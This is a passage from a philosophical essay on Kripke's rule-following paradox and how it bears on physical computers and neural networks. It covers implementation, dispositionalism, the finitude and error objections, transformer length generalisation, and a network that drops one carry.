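Putnam later turned against functionalism with the even more extreme claim that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. Consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so each of the seven minutes can be treated as a different physical state. If we count the first, third, fifth and seventh as A and the others as B, the rock has gone through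 the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. With other groupings, it would have run any other automaton of this kind.

Chalmers replies that running a program takes more than passing through the right sequence of states once. If state A leads to state B in the program, the rock would have to move from A to B however it came to be in A. The rock isn't that reliable, because a passing cloud could have changed what it did next. It must also meet this requirement for instructions that are never used. If C leads to D in the program, the rock must have a state corresponding to C that would lead to one corresponding to D, even if it never enters either.

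These requirements are easier to meet than they look. Chalmers shows that an object can meet them for every automaton without inputs if it has a clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. The requirements are harder to meet for automata with inputs, but still too easy. For example, suppose a program tests whether each input is a prime number and outputs 0 whatever the result. A device that simply outputs 0 every time also counts as running this program if it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

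Chalmers concludes that the mistake is to treat each state of the program as having no parts. He proposes a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components that affect one another. To run one, a physical system needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Contrived implementations are still possible, but they grow very fast. One with three components triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

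This account suits neural networks well, because a network's state at each layer is a list of numbers. It also explains how programs with the same input-output map, such as x + y and (x − y) + 2y, can differ. When x is 68 and y is 57, a machine running the second program has a part that holds 11 and would hold a different number if x were different. Whether a machine has such a part is a causal fact about it. But chips reuse the same memory for successive layers, so a component doesn't always have its own region. Chalmers recognises this problem in computers that move data around in memory and suggests a more flexible definition to handle it.

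The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes another attempt to exclude the rock. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) propose that a physical state must not reveal more about the course of the computation than the program state it stands for. Suppose a rock warms in the sun, and someone labels its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. The exact temperature reveals whether this is the first 1 or the second, but the symbol "1" alone doesn't, so by their standard the rock isn't computing.

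In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz doubts that such restrictions work. The philosopher Jack Copeland had proposed that nobody may draw up the labels after the event and that the machine must behave correctly in counterfactual cases. Scheutz argues that almost any object can still meet both conditions. But his construction uses automata whose states have no parts, and Chalmers had already rejected such automata as a model of computation for similar reasons.

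Chalmers therefore has a good answer to Putnam. A rock doesn't run network A, and a working chip can. His answer to Kripke is weaker. He requires a machine to make the right transitions "in all (or perhaps most) situations". If it must do so in all situations, then the faulty core doesn't run the manufacturer's program, and neither does any other core, since every core fails if it gets hot enough. If most situations are enough, then the faulty core runs the manufacturer's program with an occasional error, but it also runs a rival program that gives 0 for the power of 53. A healthy core would count as running the rival too, because the two programs differ so rarely.

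Chalmers accepts that a single object can run several programs at once. This isn't a problem for his purposes, because he needs only an objective fact about whether an object runs a given program. Kripke's challenge is to find what makes one of those programs the standard for judging which of the object's outputs are errors.

### Laws and functions

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler 1987) was an early reply to Kripke's argument. Stabler claims that a minor and natural addition to the standard account of computing avoids Kripke's circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who require a machine's transitions between states to be lawful. This requirement helps with multiplication, because a law covers cases that never arise. A machine may wear out before anyone enters a particular pair of numbers, but the laws that govern its circuits still determine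 what it would have done with them in working order.

The difficulty is the phrase "in working order", because the laws of nature govern overheated circuits as well as cool ones. A defender of Stabler could avoid circularity by specifying normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and voltages, without mentioning addition. But another choice of range could make the machine compute a different function, so something has to explain why this range is the right one. For a commercial chip, the explanation is that the manufacturer chose it, but an object from the sky has no manufacturer. A normal range of conditions also doesn't help with the faulty core, which gave its wrong answers during ordinary use.

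Piccinini's mechanistic account deals with error more directly. It treats a computer as a mechanism whose parts have functions, and the computer miscomputes when its parts fail to perform them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer is programmed to compute a function f but malfunctions and gives a different output. On a purely causal account, it has successfully computed some other function, g, whereas on the mechanistic account it has failed to compute f, which is what an engineer would say.

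This distinguishes the faulty core from a working core of a different design, but it depends on where functions come from. Burgess points out that "function" can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. A pump in an artificial heart is for moving blood because someone designed it to do that. Burgess denies that natural selection gives a natural heart a purpose in the same sense, although many philosophers of biology disagree. If he is right, the mechanistic account works for artefacts because it relies on their designers.

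*Miscomputing Individualistically* argues that a mechanistic theory can explain miscomputation without appealing to anything outside the machine. It is right that some evidence of error is internal. A computer can do the same calculation on two cores and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one core is wrong. But the comparison doesn't show which one, and if both cores have the same defect, their results will match.

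The mechanistic account applies clearly to the chip that runs a trained network, because the chip's parts are for multiplying, adding and storing numbers. It is harder to apply to the weights, because no engineer designed a particular weight in a large network to help carry a 1. If groups of weights have functions, those functions must come from training or from the people who use the network, and the mechanistic account needs a further argument to establish which functions they are.

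### Do ordinary computers have the same problem?

Kripke used machines to make a point about minds, and Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, applies it to the machines themselves. The standard view defines a computer as a physical machine for performing computations. Buechner argues that if no physical fact settles which function a machine computes, this definition is in doubt and we may never know what computers are.

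He pictures the machine's operation as a branching path. An observer can treat each step as normal in computing one function or as a breakdown in computing another. With two choices at each step, ten steps allow 1,024 paths. Counting breakdowns doesn't identify the right path, because an observer can always reduce the count to zero by choosing the function that matches whatever the machine did.

Buechner also denies that his skepticism is the weak kind, which allows that some source of evidence could settle the matter. The obvious response is that the users or makers of a computer stipulate its function. Buechner asks which users have the authority to do so and what they have to know, but he does not answer.

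His conclusion seems too strong for ordinary computers. Engineers know what a chip is supposed to do because they wrote its specification, and they can test the chip against it. But the argument does establish that the specification is part of the explanation, and a complete physical description of the chip would leave it out. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a computer's function is a purely physical property of it, but not for an engineer whose explanation can include the people who built it.

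### When are two signs the same?

The argument so far has assumed that a machine can receive the same input twice. Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, argues that this assumption raises another version of the puzzle. Dispositionalism is the view that what a speaker would do fixes which rule she follows. To state her dispositions, a philosopher must say something like "whenever she hears 'plus', she answers with the sum". But no two utterances of "plus" sound exactly alike. Some rule must decide which sounds count as the same word, and Lane argues that a speaker who recognises the word is already following that rule. Her dispositions therefore can't explain how she can follow rules at all.

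Lane finds the same point in Wittgenstein, who asks how someone continuing the series 2, 2, 2 knows what to write after the five-hundredth 2. That person has to write "the same figure" again, but the skeptic can interpret "same" in deviant ways, just as he did with "count".

Neural networks seem to escape this objection because they receive numbers instead of sounds or marks. Each token in the vocabulary has its own whole number, so "+" gets the same number every time. The voltages that store this number vary slightly each time, but the circuits treat all voltages within a certain range alike, so nobody has to recognise them as the same. A dispositionalist can therefore state what the network would do without assuming that it follows a rule.

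Token numbers only partly settle which inputs count as the same. Many systems give "57" one token number at the start of a line and another after a space, so what a reader sees as the same numeral reaches the network as two unrelated inputs. If the network treats them alike, it has learned to, and it may not do so in every sum. So someone who says that a network gives 125 whenever it is asked for 68 + 57 is using a human standard to group different inputs.

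Voltages could also have corresponded to numbers differently, as the four-digit adder illustrates. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes how to group a system's physical states into abstract ones from what those abstract states stand for. A commercial chip's circuits and its designers' conventions determine the grouping. But a fixed token number for "+" doesn't determine whether "+" stands for plus or quus.

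Lane considers a similar reply about people, in which the physical causes of a speaker's responses define what counts as the same sign. He rejects it because he thinks a rule-follower must be conscious of following a rule. A fragile vase that doesn't break when someone drops it, he points out, hasn't made a mistake. This requirement would exclude present-day networks if they lack self-consciousness, but Boghossian's modest reading of Kripke requires only that something determine which outputs are correct. On that reading, it is enough for defining the network's dispositions that the same token number can occur twice, but the dispositionalist still has to show that those dispositions favour plus over quus.

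## Can finite dispositions single out addition?

According to the simplest version of dispositionalism, a speaker means plus by "+" if she would answer every question of the form "m + n" with the sum. This theory easily distinguishes plus from quus as Kripke first defined it. Nobody has ever asked the speaker for 68 + 57, but she would have answered 125 if asked, whereas a quadder would have answered 5.

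Kripke responds by redefining quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for larger numbers. Some numbers are too large for her because she is mortal. At one digit per second, reading out a number with a trillion digits would take more than 31,000 years, so she would die before hearing the whole question. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls these numbers inaccessible. He argues that short names such as 10^(10^12) don't solve the problem, because a speaker has to learn exponents through a definition, in words that already have a fixed meaning.

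The finitude objection is that a speaker's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, while addition covers infinitely many. It threatens even a weak form of dispositionalism, which says only that two speakers who mean different things must also differ in some disposition. If someone who means plus and someone who means the redefined quus would respond identically to every sum, their dispositions don't determine which of them means plus.

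### A glass on Alpha Centauri

In an early reply, *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) doubts that dispositions are finite. There are infinitely many places where a brittle glass would break, and infinitely many ways it would break. It would break against a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay before any spacecraft could get it there. Similarly, Blackburn says, the answer a speaker would accept for a huge sum is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she is disposed to use, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that many times.

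The skeptic might suggest that a speaker is disposed to say "3 + 5 = 8" except in the middle of an enormous calculation. Blackburn compares this to suggesting that a glass is "shmittle" rather than brittle, meaning that it breaks when struck except in certain cases nobody has observed. Anyone who takes this seriously must doubt every disposition, so the problem isn't specific to addition. Blackburn also points out that communities are finite. If one speaker's limits leave it open whether she means plus, her community's limits do too, so Kripke can't escape the objection by appealing to agreement among speakers.

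Boghossian accepts that a finite thing can have infinitely many dispositions but denies that the speaker resembles the glass. The glass would break on Alpha Centauri because of its physical structure, which would be the same there as on Earth. The speaker could answer a trillion-digit sum only if she had a different nature, with far more memory and a far longer life. Similarly, a Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a Bentley, even though it could if it were as powerful as a Ferrari. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone with a brain the size of the universe might beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that this doesn't give anyone the potential to become world champion.

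This reply is convincing about memory but less so about lifespan. The glass, like the speaker, would decay because of what it is made of, and Blackburn ignores that when he says that it would break on Alpha Centauri. If the speaker can work through a huge sum on paper in small steps, she needs no extra memory, and her death before she finishes is more like the decay of the glass. But Blackburn has to describe those steps purely in terms of what she would do. He can't say that she "uses a procedure" because, as the Encyclopedia objects, using a procedure is already following a rule.

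Charlie Martin and John Heil offered another defence, arguing that a thing can keep a disposition even when something would stop it from showing. In an example from David Lewis, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment it falls. Similarly, the speaker may be disposed to add inaccessible numbers even though she never would. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird reply that the speaker's limits are part of her, unlike the sorcerer, who is outside the glass.

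Martin and Heil also describe her mastery of plus as a state that is "ready to go" for any numbers she becomes able to consider. In a Turing machine, the table of instructions is separate from the tape that stores the numbers, so lengthening the tape does not change the instructions. Boghossian answers that the part of her brain that holds the instructions will also fail eventually, and someone still has to say which instructions it embodies.

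### Other things being equal

A dispositionalist might say that the speaker would give the sum *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). Kripke asks what this phrase stands for. If it means that someone has packed her skull with extra brain matter, nobody knows what she would say, since she might go mad or start following a quus-like rule. He suspects that the claim seems plausible only because people hear it as "if she had the means to carry out her intentions", which presupposes that she intends plus and not quus.

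The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1990 that science doesn't meet Kripke's standard either. Physicists accept the ideal gas laws, which describe perfectly elastic molecules in perfectly sealed containers, even though nobody knows what would happen if such things existed. Båve's *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions* summarises the general argument: there must be some way for such laws to be true without being trivial, since the sciences rely on them. Martin Kusch objects that a qualification good enough for science may not be good enough for a theory of meaning.

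Fodor is right that ignorance proves little here. Boghossian concedes that Kripke's remarks about enlarged brains show only that nobody can now assert the dispositional theory, not that it is false, which is again the difference between the evidential and constitutive questions. But the comparison with gases also shows that the dispositionalist lacks an independent way to choose her idealization. A physicist can list what the gas laws ignore, such as the forces between molecules, without mentioning the laws. She can also thin out a real gas and watch its behaviour approach what the laws predict. The dispositionalist can likewise state the limit "too little memory" without mentioning addition, but there are many ways to enlarge a brain. If some would produce sums and others quus-like answers, she has to say which enlargement counts, and she can't justify her choice by saying that it produces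 sums.

### Two hundred entries and an instruction to repeat

The best way to avoid appealing to imaginary brains is to build addition from steps that real people can do. Båve groups Jared Warren's 2020 account with Blackburn's and two others that take this approach. On these accounts, a speaker can reach the sum of any two numbers through simpler subtasks. According to the Encyclopedia, Warren admits that his answer to the finitude objection depends on answering the objection about mistakes, for which he appeals to normal conditions.

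Column addition makes the strongest case. In each column the speaker has two digits and a carry, which is 0 or 1. She writes one digit and carries 0 or 1 to the next column. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations, and an examiner who allowed three seconds for each could test her on all of them in ten minutes. This is how she would work out 68 + 57:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
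|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 and 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Besides the 200 entries, she needs only a disposition to move one column to the left and repeat the step until no digits or carry remain. It is easy to prove that this gives the right sum for numbers of any length. In every entry, the digit she writes plus ten times the carry out equals the two digits plus the carry in. For example, if the digits are 8 and 7 and the carry in is 0, she writes 5 and carries 1, and 5 + 10 = 8 + 7 + 0. Each step therefore preserves the total, so the whole procedure does too.

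This account rules out Kripke's original quus without testing the speaker on any number above 56. The same table entry, for 8, 7 and a carry of 0, applies to the ones column of both 8 + 7 and 68 + 57, and nothing in that column shows whether either number is 57 or more. The account also doesn't restart the regress of interpretations. When the speaker offered column addition as an instruction, the skeptic could ask what she meant by "carry". Here the table describes what she would do, so she doesn't have to read or interpret it.

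The account also fits Lawson's (2025) reply to Kripke in *Kripkenstein's Monster*. Kripke often describes the difficulty as fitting something infinite into a finite mind, but Lawson argues that a speaker doesn't need to hold infinitely many answers in her mind, only to be able to carry on a process as far as each new case requires. Kripke himself remarks in a footnote that an infinite table of sums wouldn't help her, because the skeptic could reinterpret it.

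The skeptic now challenges the instruction to repeat, asking what makes it true that she is disposed to repeat the step, and not to repeat it until column N and then write 5 as the answer to the whole sum. If N is large enough, nobody will ever get that far. Both descriptions fit all 200 entries and every repetition she could ever perform.

The dispositionalist has a good reply, which is that a device can do something new at column N only if it somehow counts the columns. A machine with k internal states that receives the same column over and over must soon repeat itself, like the 1,000-state machine that had to square a huge number. It does everything it will ever do with such columns in the first k. An adder with two states, one for each carry value, can't do anything at the millionth such column that it hasn't done by the second. So if the speaker contains no counter, that fact about her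 seems to favour "repeat" over "repeat until column N".

But this is a proof about an abstract machine with two states, and no physical adder has only two. Boghossian shows why this matters with a simpler device, taken from Stabler. A wire passes on every pulse it receives, so it seems to compute the function that returns each number unchanged. It has no counter, but each pulse wears it slightly. Suppose it burns out after the fifty-seventh. Stabler says that it was still computing that function, because a wire that had remained a conductor would have passed on the fifty-eighth. Boghossian replies that someone could instead take the wire's normal condition to be conducting for 57 pulses and then losing the connection. The burnt-out wire would then be working as it should.

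The speaker has a similar limit, since she tires and ages and will stop at some column. The lack of a counter excludes rivals that would need a special mechanism to switch behaviour, but not a rival whose threshold lies beyond the point where she breaks down. To exclude that one, the dispositionalist has to explain why her breakdown interrupts the rule rather than marking where it ends, which requires a standard for what counts as a malfunction.

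Båve thinks dispositionalists should never have promised to account for huge sums. Someone can mean prime by "prime" without being disposed to say of every number whether it is prime. For plus, he suggests a disposition to make the obvious inference that if one group has m members, another has n, and they share none, then together they have m + n. This is a more realistic account of what most people know about addition. But a speaker can make the inference only with numerals short enough for her to take in. Someone who meant the redefined quus would make it in all the same cases, so the inference needs the same generality that the 200 entries needed.

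### Would fixing a few words fix the rest?

Sprevak (2008) argues in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis* that if the dispositionalist could settle what "repeat" and a few similar words mean, she might be able to account for the rest of language with little further work. He points out that most replies to Kripke cover only certain words, such as proper names or words connected with human evolution. He asks how someone could extend a successful reply to all the others, without claiming to refute the skeptic himself.

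Sprevak's answer begins with the Church-Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute any function a person could work out by a finite step-by-step procedure. A single universal machine can compute all of them. It needs very few basic instructions, such as "scan symbol", "erase symbol" and "move left", and one design has only one instruction. Sprevak then assumes that a computer could in principle decide whether a word applies to a given case. If so, some procedure built from those basic instructions decides it. Fixing the meanings of the instructions would then also fix the procedures, and with them the correct use of every other word.

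Sprevak accepts that the skeptic can still attack the basic instructions, for example by suggesting that "scan" means squan, which is the same as scanning except that the result is always 5 if the symbol is "57". He also leaves open whether people follow such procedures.

His argument moves the difficulty raised by the finitude objection but doesn't reduce it. Column addition needs only a few basic instructions, such as "move left", but each has infinitely many applications. To settle what "move left" means, the dispositionalist has to settle what it requires at the trillionth column as well as at the third. A rival instruction that means "move left until column N, then stay put" fits the same finite record of use if N is large enough. Sprevak's universal machine also needs unlimited memory, which no speaker has.

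### The same network without its limits

Martin and Heil's distinction between a rule and the limits on using it looks more promising for networks than for people. A brain wears out, but engineers can store a network's weights in a file and run them on a new chip when the old one fails. Network A, the small network that outputs x + y, is the ideal case. Without the limits of its number format, the same two weights would give x + y for every pair of whole numbers. Removing those limits leaves the network itself unchanged, whereas giving a Golf a Ferrari's power changes the car.

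An engineer describes network A in exact arithmetic by writing "x + y" and saying that the ideal chip adds without rounding. The skeptic can still ask what she means by "+". If she means quus, she has described an ideal chip that computes quus. The idealisation therefore picks out addition only if something already makes it true that she means addition.

Larger networks raise a further problem, because "the same network without its limits" can describe several different functions. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer uses an operation called attention to update each token's list of numbers with information from other tokens. Attention gives every available token a score, turns the scores into shares that total 1, and mixes the tokens' numbers in those proportions. To add two numbers written in the usual way, a transformer needs attention, or something like it, to bring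 together the two digits in each column.

Attention doesn't by itself take account of word order, so engineers usually add information about each token's position. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a table with one row of trained numbers for each of 1,024 positions, and no row for position 1,025. To extend GPT-2 to longer inputs, someone could fill each new row with zeros, copy row 1,024 into it, or repeat the table from row 1. Like plus and quus, the three resulting networks give the same outputs over a limited range, here every input GPT-2 can take, and in general they differ beyond it. Nothing in GPT-2's weights makes any one of them the correct extension.

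Many newer transformers encode positions with a formula. One common method rotates the numbers for each token by angles proportional to its position, which works for position 1,025 or 1,000,000 as well as for position 3. The weights and the formula then determine what the network would output for a longer input, but they don't guarantee the right sum. Barman and colleagues found that networks that add well often fail on longer numbers.

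Part of the difficulty with long inputs is that attention spreads out. Suppose the token the network needs scores higher than each of the others by a gap g. If there are n tokens, its share of the attention is:

1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−g))

If the right token scores 10 higher than each of the others, it gets 99.6% of the attention among 100 tokens, but only about 2% among a million. In most transformers the weights limit this gap, because the network rescales its numbers before scoring them, so any single token's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the input grows.

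Exact arithmetic doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the gap is 18 and the chip calculates the shares in 16-bit half precision. It sets the highest term to 1, and each of the others is e^(−18), or about 0.000000015. Half precision rounds this to zero, so the right token gets all the attention however long the input is. In exact arithmetic the small terms remain, and about 66 million of them would take half the attention. A network could therefore add correctly on very long inputs because of rounding and fail in exact arithmetic. We can imagine the network without a length limit either by keeping its number format or by using exact arithmetic, and these two choices give different functions.

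An engineer could avoid long inputs by making the network do one step at a time. An ordinary program gives it two digits and a carry, and it returns a digit and a carry. The program stores these intermediate results on a scratchpad and moves to the next column. The program can give the network only 200 different inputs, so the engineer can test them all. If every output is right, the network and program together will add numbers of any length, as long as the program keeps running.

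In this arrangement, however, the instruction to repeat is in the program. Someone could replace that program with one that repeats until column N and then writes 5, without changing the weights. The weights determine only how to add one column, so whether the whole system computes plus or quus depends on the program. A language model can instead keep a scratchpad by writing out its working as text and reading it back, in which case the weights determine more of the procedure. But the working then takes up room in the input. At ten tokens per column, a thousand-digit sum needs 10,000 tokens, so the questions about positions and attention apply again.

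### What do the Turing-completeness proofs assume?

Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, there is a transformer that carries out the same computation. This might seem to show that transformers can follow rules without limit. In their construction, each token the transformer outputs records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer uses attention to retrieve the current symbol at a given tape position from the last step that wrote there.

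The proof assumes that the network can store numbers to any precision. For example, the network labels the token at position t with the fraction 1/t, and these fractions get closer together as t grows. By the hundred-millionth token, a 32-bit format would give about nine neighbouring positions the same value. Later proofs need far less precision, but the number of digits still has to grow with the length of the text, and a real chip uses a fixed number. Proofs about other architectures make similar assumptions. Sprevak notes that recurrent networks, which take their own earlier results as input, count as universal machines if their signals have infinite precision.

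Pérez and colleagues also set no limit on running time. Their network can write any number of tokens before giving an answer, and it can attend to all of them. A real language model can use only a limited window of recent tokens, and only finitely many different windows are possible. If it always picks the most probable token and writes for long enough, some window must recur, and the model then repeats the same text forever. Such a model is a very large finite automaton.

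Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem gives no reason to think that a network computes plus rather than quus. Both functions are computable, whatever threshold quus has. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist for every computable function, so it can't determine which function a particular set of weights computes. Barman and colleagues make a related point when they say that Turing completeness doesn't give models a general ability to follow rules.

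### Which idealisations do the weights support?

A reasonable test is whether the existing description of the network already gives an output for the new case. If positions come from a formula that covers every whole number, a longer input passes the test, and the network's output for it is as much a mathematical fact as its current outputs. GPT-2 with a 1,025th position fails, because its position table has no row for that position and someone would have to invent one. Many proofs about transformers replace the usual attention shares with a rule that gives all the attention to the highest score. This change also fails the test, because it replaces one of the network's operations with another.

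The network with exact arithmetic passes the test, but so does the same network with its rounding left in. Where their outputs differ, the weights don't determine which one counts as the network without its limits. An engineer can sensibly choose exact arithmetic because she wanted an adder and regards rounding as a nuisance, but that reason comes from her purpose, not the weights.

This gives the dispositionalist more than Kripke allowed. A network can have determinate outputs for inputs far beyond any that anyone will run, so she doesn't need to speculate about enlarged brains. But those outputs may not be sums. If the network's formula gives 7 for some pair of trillion-digit numbers, she has to say either that the network never computed addition or that 7 is a mistake, and she can't determine which from its dispositions alone.

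## What makes an output a mistake and not the right answer to another rule?

A pupil answers 28 when her teacher asks for 19 + 19. She added the two 9s to get 18, wrote down the 8 and forgot to carry the 1, as she always does when a column comes to 10 or more. Her teacher says that the pupil means addition by "+" and is bad at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, points out that a simple dispositionalist can't agree. If what the pupil would answer fixes what she means, she means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is its correct value for 19 and 19.

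Carry-free addition adds the digits in each column and keeps only the last digit of each total. It is as well defined as quus, and it agrees with addition whenever no column reaches 10. For 23 + 45, both functions give 68. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less, so a pupil who never carries still gets many sums right. Her answers are consistent both with making mistakes in addition and with following the carry-free rule correctly.

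This is the error objection. Unlike the finitude objection, it applies to sums a speaker can answer, so giving her more time or memory would not help the dispositionalist. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, gives the example of people who call white things red under certain lighting. If their dispositions fix what "red" means, the word correctly applies to white things in that light.

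### Good conditions

To allow for mistakes, a dispositionalist can count only the answers a speaker would give under good conditions, when she is sober, rested and in no hurry. If she fails to carry at midnight, that answer then has no bearing on what she means. But the dispositionalist has to say what makes conditions good. If they are good because she adds in them, the explanation is circular, since it assumes that she means addition. Someone who thought she meant carry-free addition could choose midnight as the good condition and treat her morning answers as the mistakes.

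Guardo calls this the privilege problem and develops it from remarks by Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi. Even if the dispositionalist finds conditions in which the speaker always gives the sum, he still needs a reason why her dispositions in those conditions, rather than her dispositions when drunk, determine what she means. Since his theory is supposed to explain meaning in other terms, the reason can't mention what she means. Reiland (2024) suggests in *Rule‐Following II* that this demand may be what makes the error objection persuasive.

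Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, considers two ways of avoiding the circle. One is to imagine an ideal speaker who never tires, never loses concentration and has all the memory she needs, but Kripke's point about enlarged brains counts against this. The other is to pick out standard conditions by some independent fact, perhaps about human biology or evolution. Berg finds this more promising and tests it on Warren's 2020 theory.

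### Warren's normal conditions

On Warren's theory, a speaker means addition by "+" if, in normal situations, she has a general and stable disposition to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. For example, she isn't drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air. A disposition is general if she shows it in the overwhelming majority of situations of a certain class. It is stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more and more independent attempts.

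This deals well with occasional slips. Warren describes someone who forgets to carry the 1 at the seventeenth step of a long addition. The person has made a mistake because in normal situations they would reliably carry at that step.

Using the word "interfering" may seem to tacitly assume a standard of correctness. Berg points out that oxygen affects a speaker's answers at least as much as alcohol does, yet nobody says that oxygen interferes with her thinking. Warren replies that what counts as interference depends on the circumstances in which her cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which included oxygen. Berg has doubts about this reply but doesn't pursue them.

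The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a speaker with Warren's disposition could mean addition and answer correctly, or mean some quus-like rival and give sums by mistake. To exclude the second case, the definition of normal situations would have to rule out all of the infinitely many rivals, and the only obvious way to do that is to add the condition that she means addition.

This objection seems too demanding. If meaning addition consists in having the disposition, the second case is impossible, just as there can't be a glass of H2O that isn't water. A critic could answer that the case is at least easy to conceive, which counts against a theory offered as an analysis of our concept of meaning, and Guardo thinks dispositionalists have to offer such an analysis. Either way, Warren still has to say why meaning should be identified with this disposition and not another.

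Berg's own objections are harder to answer. One of them concerns stability. Suppose a speaker works out 68 + 57 repeatedly and always says 125. Berg defines a rule, temporal quaddition, that requires the quus answer, 5, on prime-numbered attempts and the sum on all others. The speaker's second, third, fifth and seventh answers break this rule. But primes become rarer as numbers grow, with 25 among the first 100 numbers and 78,498 among the first million. The share of her answers that break the rule therefore falls from 25% to about 8%, and it keeps falling towards zero. So by Warren's definition, her answers are stable for temporal quaddition as well as for addition.

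Warren could say that she means whichever function best fits her answers. She always says 125, so addition fits better than temporal quaddition. But carry-free addition fits the pupil's answers better than addition does, and a function defined to match everything a speaker would ever say fits best. Requiring a perfect fit would therefore mean that nobody makes mistakes, while allowing a looser fit would no longer rule out the rival functions.

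Berg also asks what puts two situations in the same class. Someone who nearly always uses "bank" for a place that keeps money may occasionally use it for the side of a river. If we grouped all her uses together, we would count those few as mistakes. Likewise, if she once says that 2 + 2 is 9, the skeptic can suggest that she was correctly using a second, rarer meaning of "+".

Warren writes, "I do not claim that errors are impossible in normal situations." He explains that his definition may have missed some interfering factor, and he mentions Boghossian's argument that no finite, non-circular list of conditions could exclude every error. Berg considers this concession fatal because such an error must be an error by some standard, and the speaker's dispositions in normal situations were supposed to be that standard.

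Warren counts a rare slip as a mistake because it departs from what the speaker does in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. That explanation doesn't cover a mistake that she makes reliably while rested and sober. Berg adapts an example from Putnam, in which a man calls both elms and beeches "elms", although he knows that they are different trees and that the word applies to only one of them. Warren's theory implies that the man's word "elm" means elm or beech, so he never misuses it. It likewise implies that the pupil who never carries is not making a mistake. The man and the pupil would probably both accept correction from an expert, and a dispositionalist could count this willingness among their dispositions. But then, as Berg says, the standard comes from outside the speaker, and someone has to explain where the experts got it.

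### Sums she has already done

The skeptic can challenge a speaker's answer even to a sum she has met before, although quus suggests otherwise. Temporal quaddition shows this, because all her attempts are at the same sum. Berg took the idea from Guardo's more general argument that the skeptic can challenge the thousandth answer to 68 + 57 as easily as the first. For example, everybody's past answers fit a function that gives the sum until the end of this year and 5 from then on. Even a speaker who had somehow answered every possible sum could not use her record to show that 125 will be the right answer to 68 + 57 next January.

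Guardo uses this to pose a dilemma for the dispositionalist. A speaker's disposition to answer 125 seems to have no date attached. If so, it can't distinguish addition from the dated rival. The dispositionalist could instead say that the speaker is now disposed to give this answer on a particular day ten years from now. Guardo replies that such a disposition would have to represent that day, and the skeptic can then ask what makes it represent that day and not another.

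The second half of the dilemma is doubtful. A glass that would break if dropped next Tuesday doesn't represent Tuesday. Similarly, a network that receives only two numbers will give the same output next January as it does now, because nothing in its calculation depends on the date. But the skeptic can accept this prediction and still say that the output will be wrong in January.

### A network that drops one carry

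When a person gets a sum wrong, there is usually something to blame, such as tiredness or a noisy room. A network can get sums wrong without anything of the kind. Network C adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Let s be the total of their ones digits and T the total of their tens digits. The network calculates:

r = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

c = r − ReLU(s − 17)

output = 10(T + c) + s − 10r

r is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The carry, c, equals r except when both numbers end in 9. In that case s is 18, the extra ReLU term is 1, and c is 0.

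| Sum | s | T | r | c | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 19 + 18 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 37 |
| 19 + 19 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 28 |

Network C gives the correct sum for 9,900 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers it accepts. For the other 100, the pairs in which both numbers end in 9, its output is 10 too low. An engineer would say that it adds with 99% accuracy. She could also say that it computes, without error, the function that gives x + y − 10 when both numbers end in 9, and x + y otherwise.

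The chip is working properly, unlike the faulty core that returned 0 for a power of 1.1, and the same weights produce both the 28 and the 37. If Warren's speaker forgets to carry, we can compare his answer with the one he normally gives. But network C normally gives 28 for 19 + 19, and it has no rested state in which it would have carried the 1.

By Warren's definition, that answer is perfectly stable, since the network never gives another one. Whether it is a mistake depends on how we group the situations. The network answers with the sum for 99% of all the pairs of numbers it accepts, and if that is an overwhelming majority, 28 is a mistake. But it never answers with the sum when both numbers end in 9, so if we consider only those pairs, 28 is what the rule requires. The engineer prefers the larger class because she was trying to build an adder. She might also say that the extra ReLU term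 is plainly a defect, but whether a network's inner structure can justify that judgement is a separate question.

### Competence and performance

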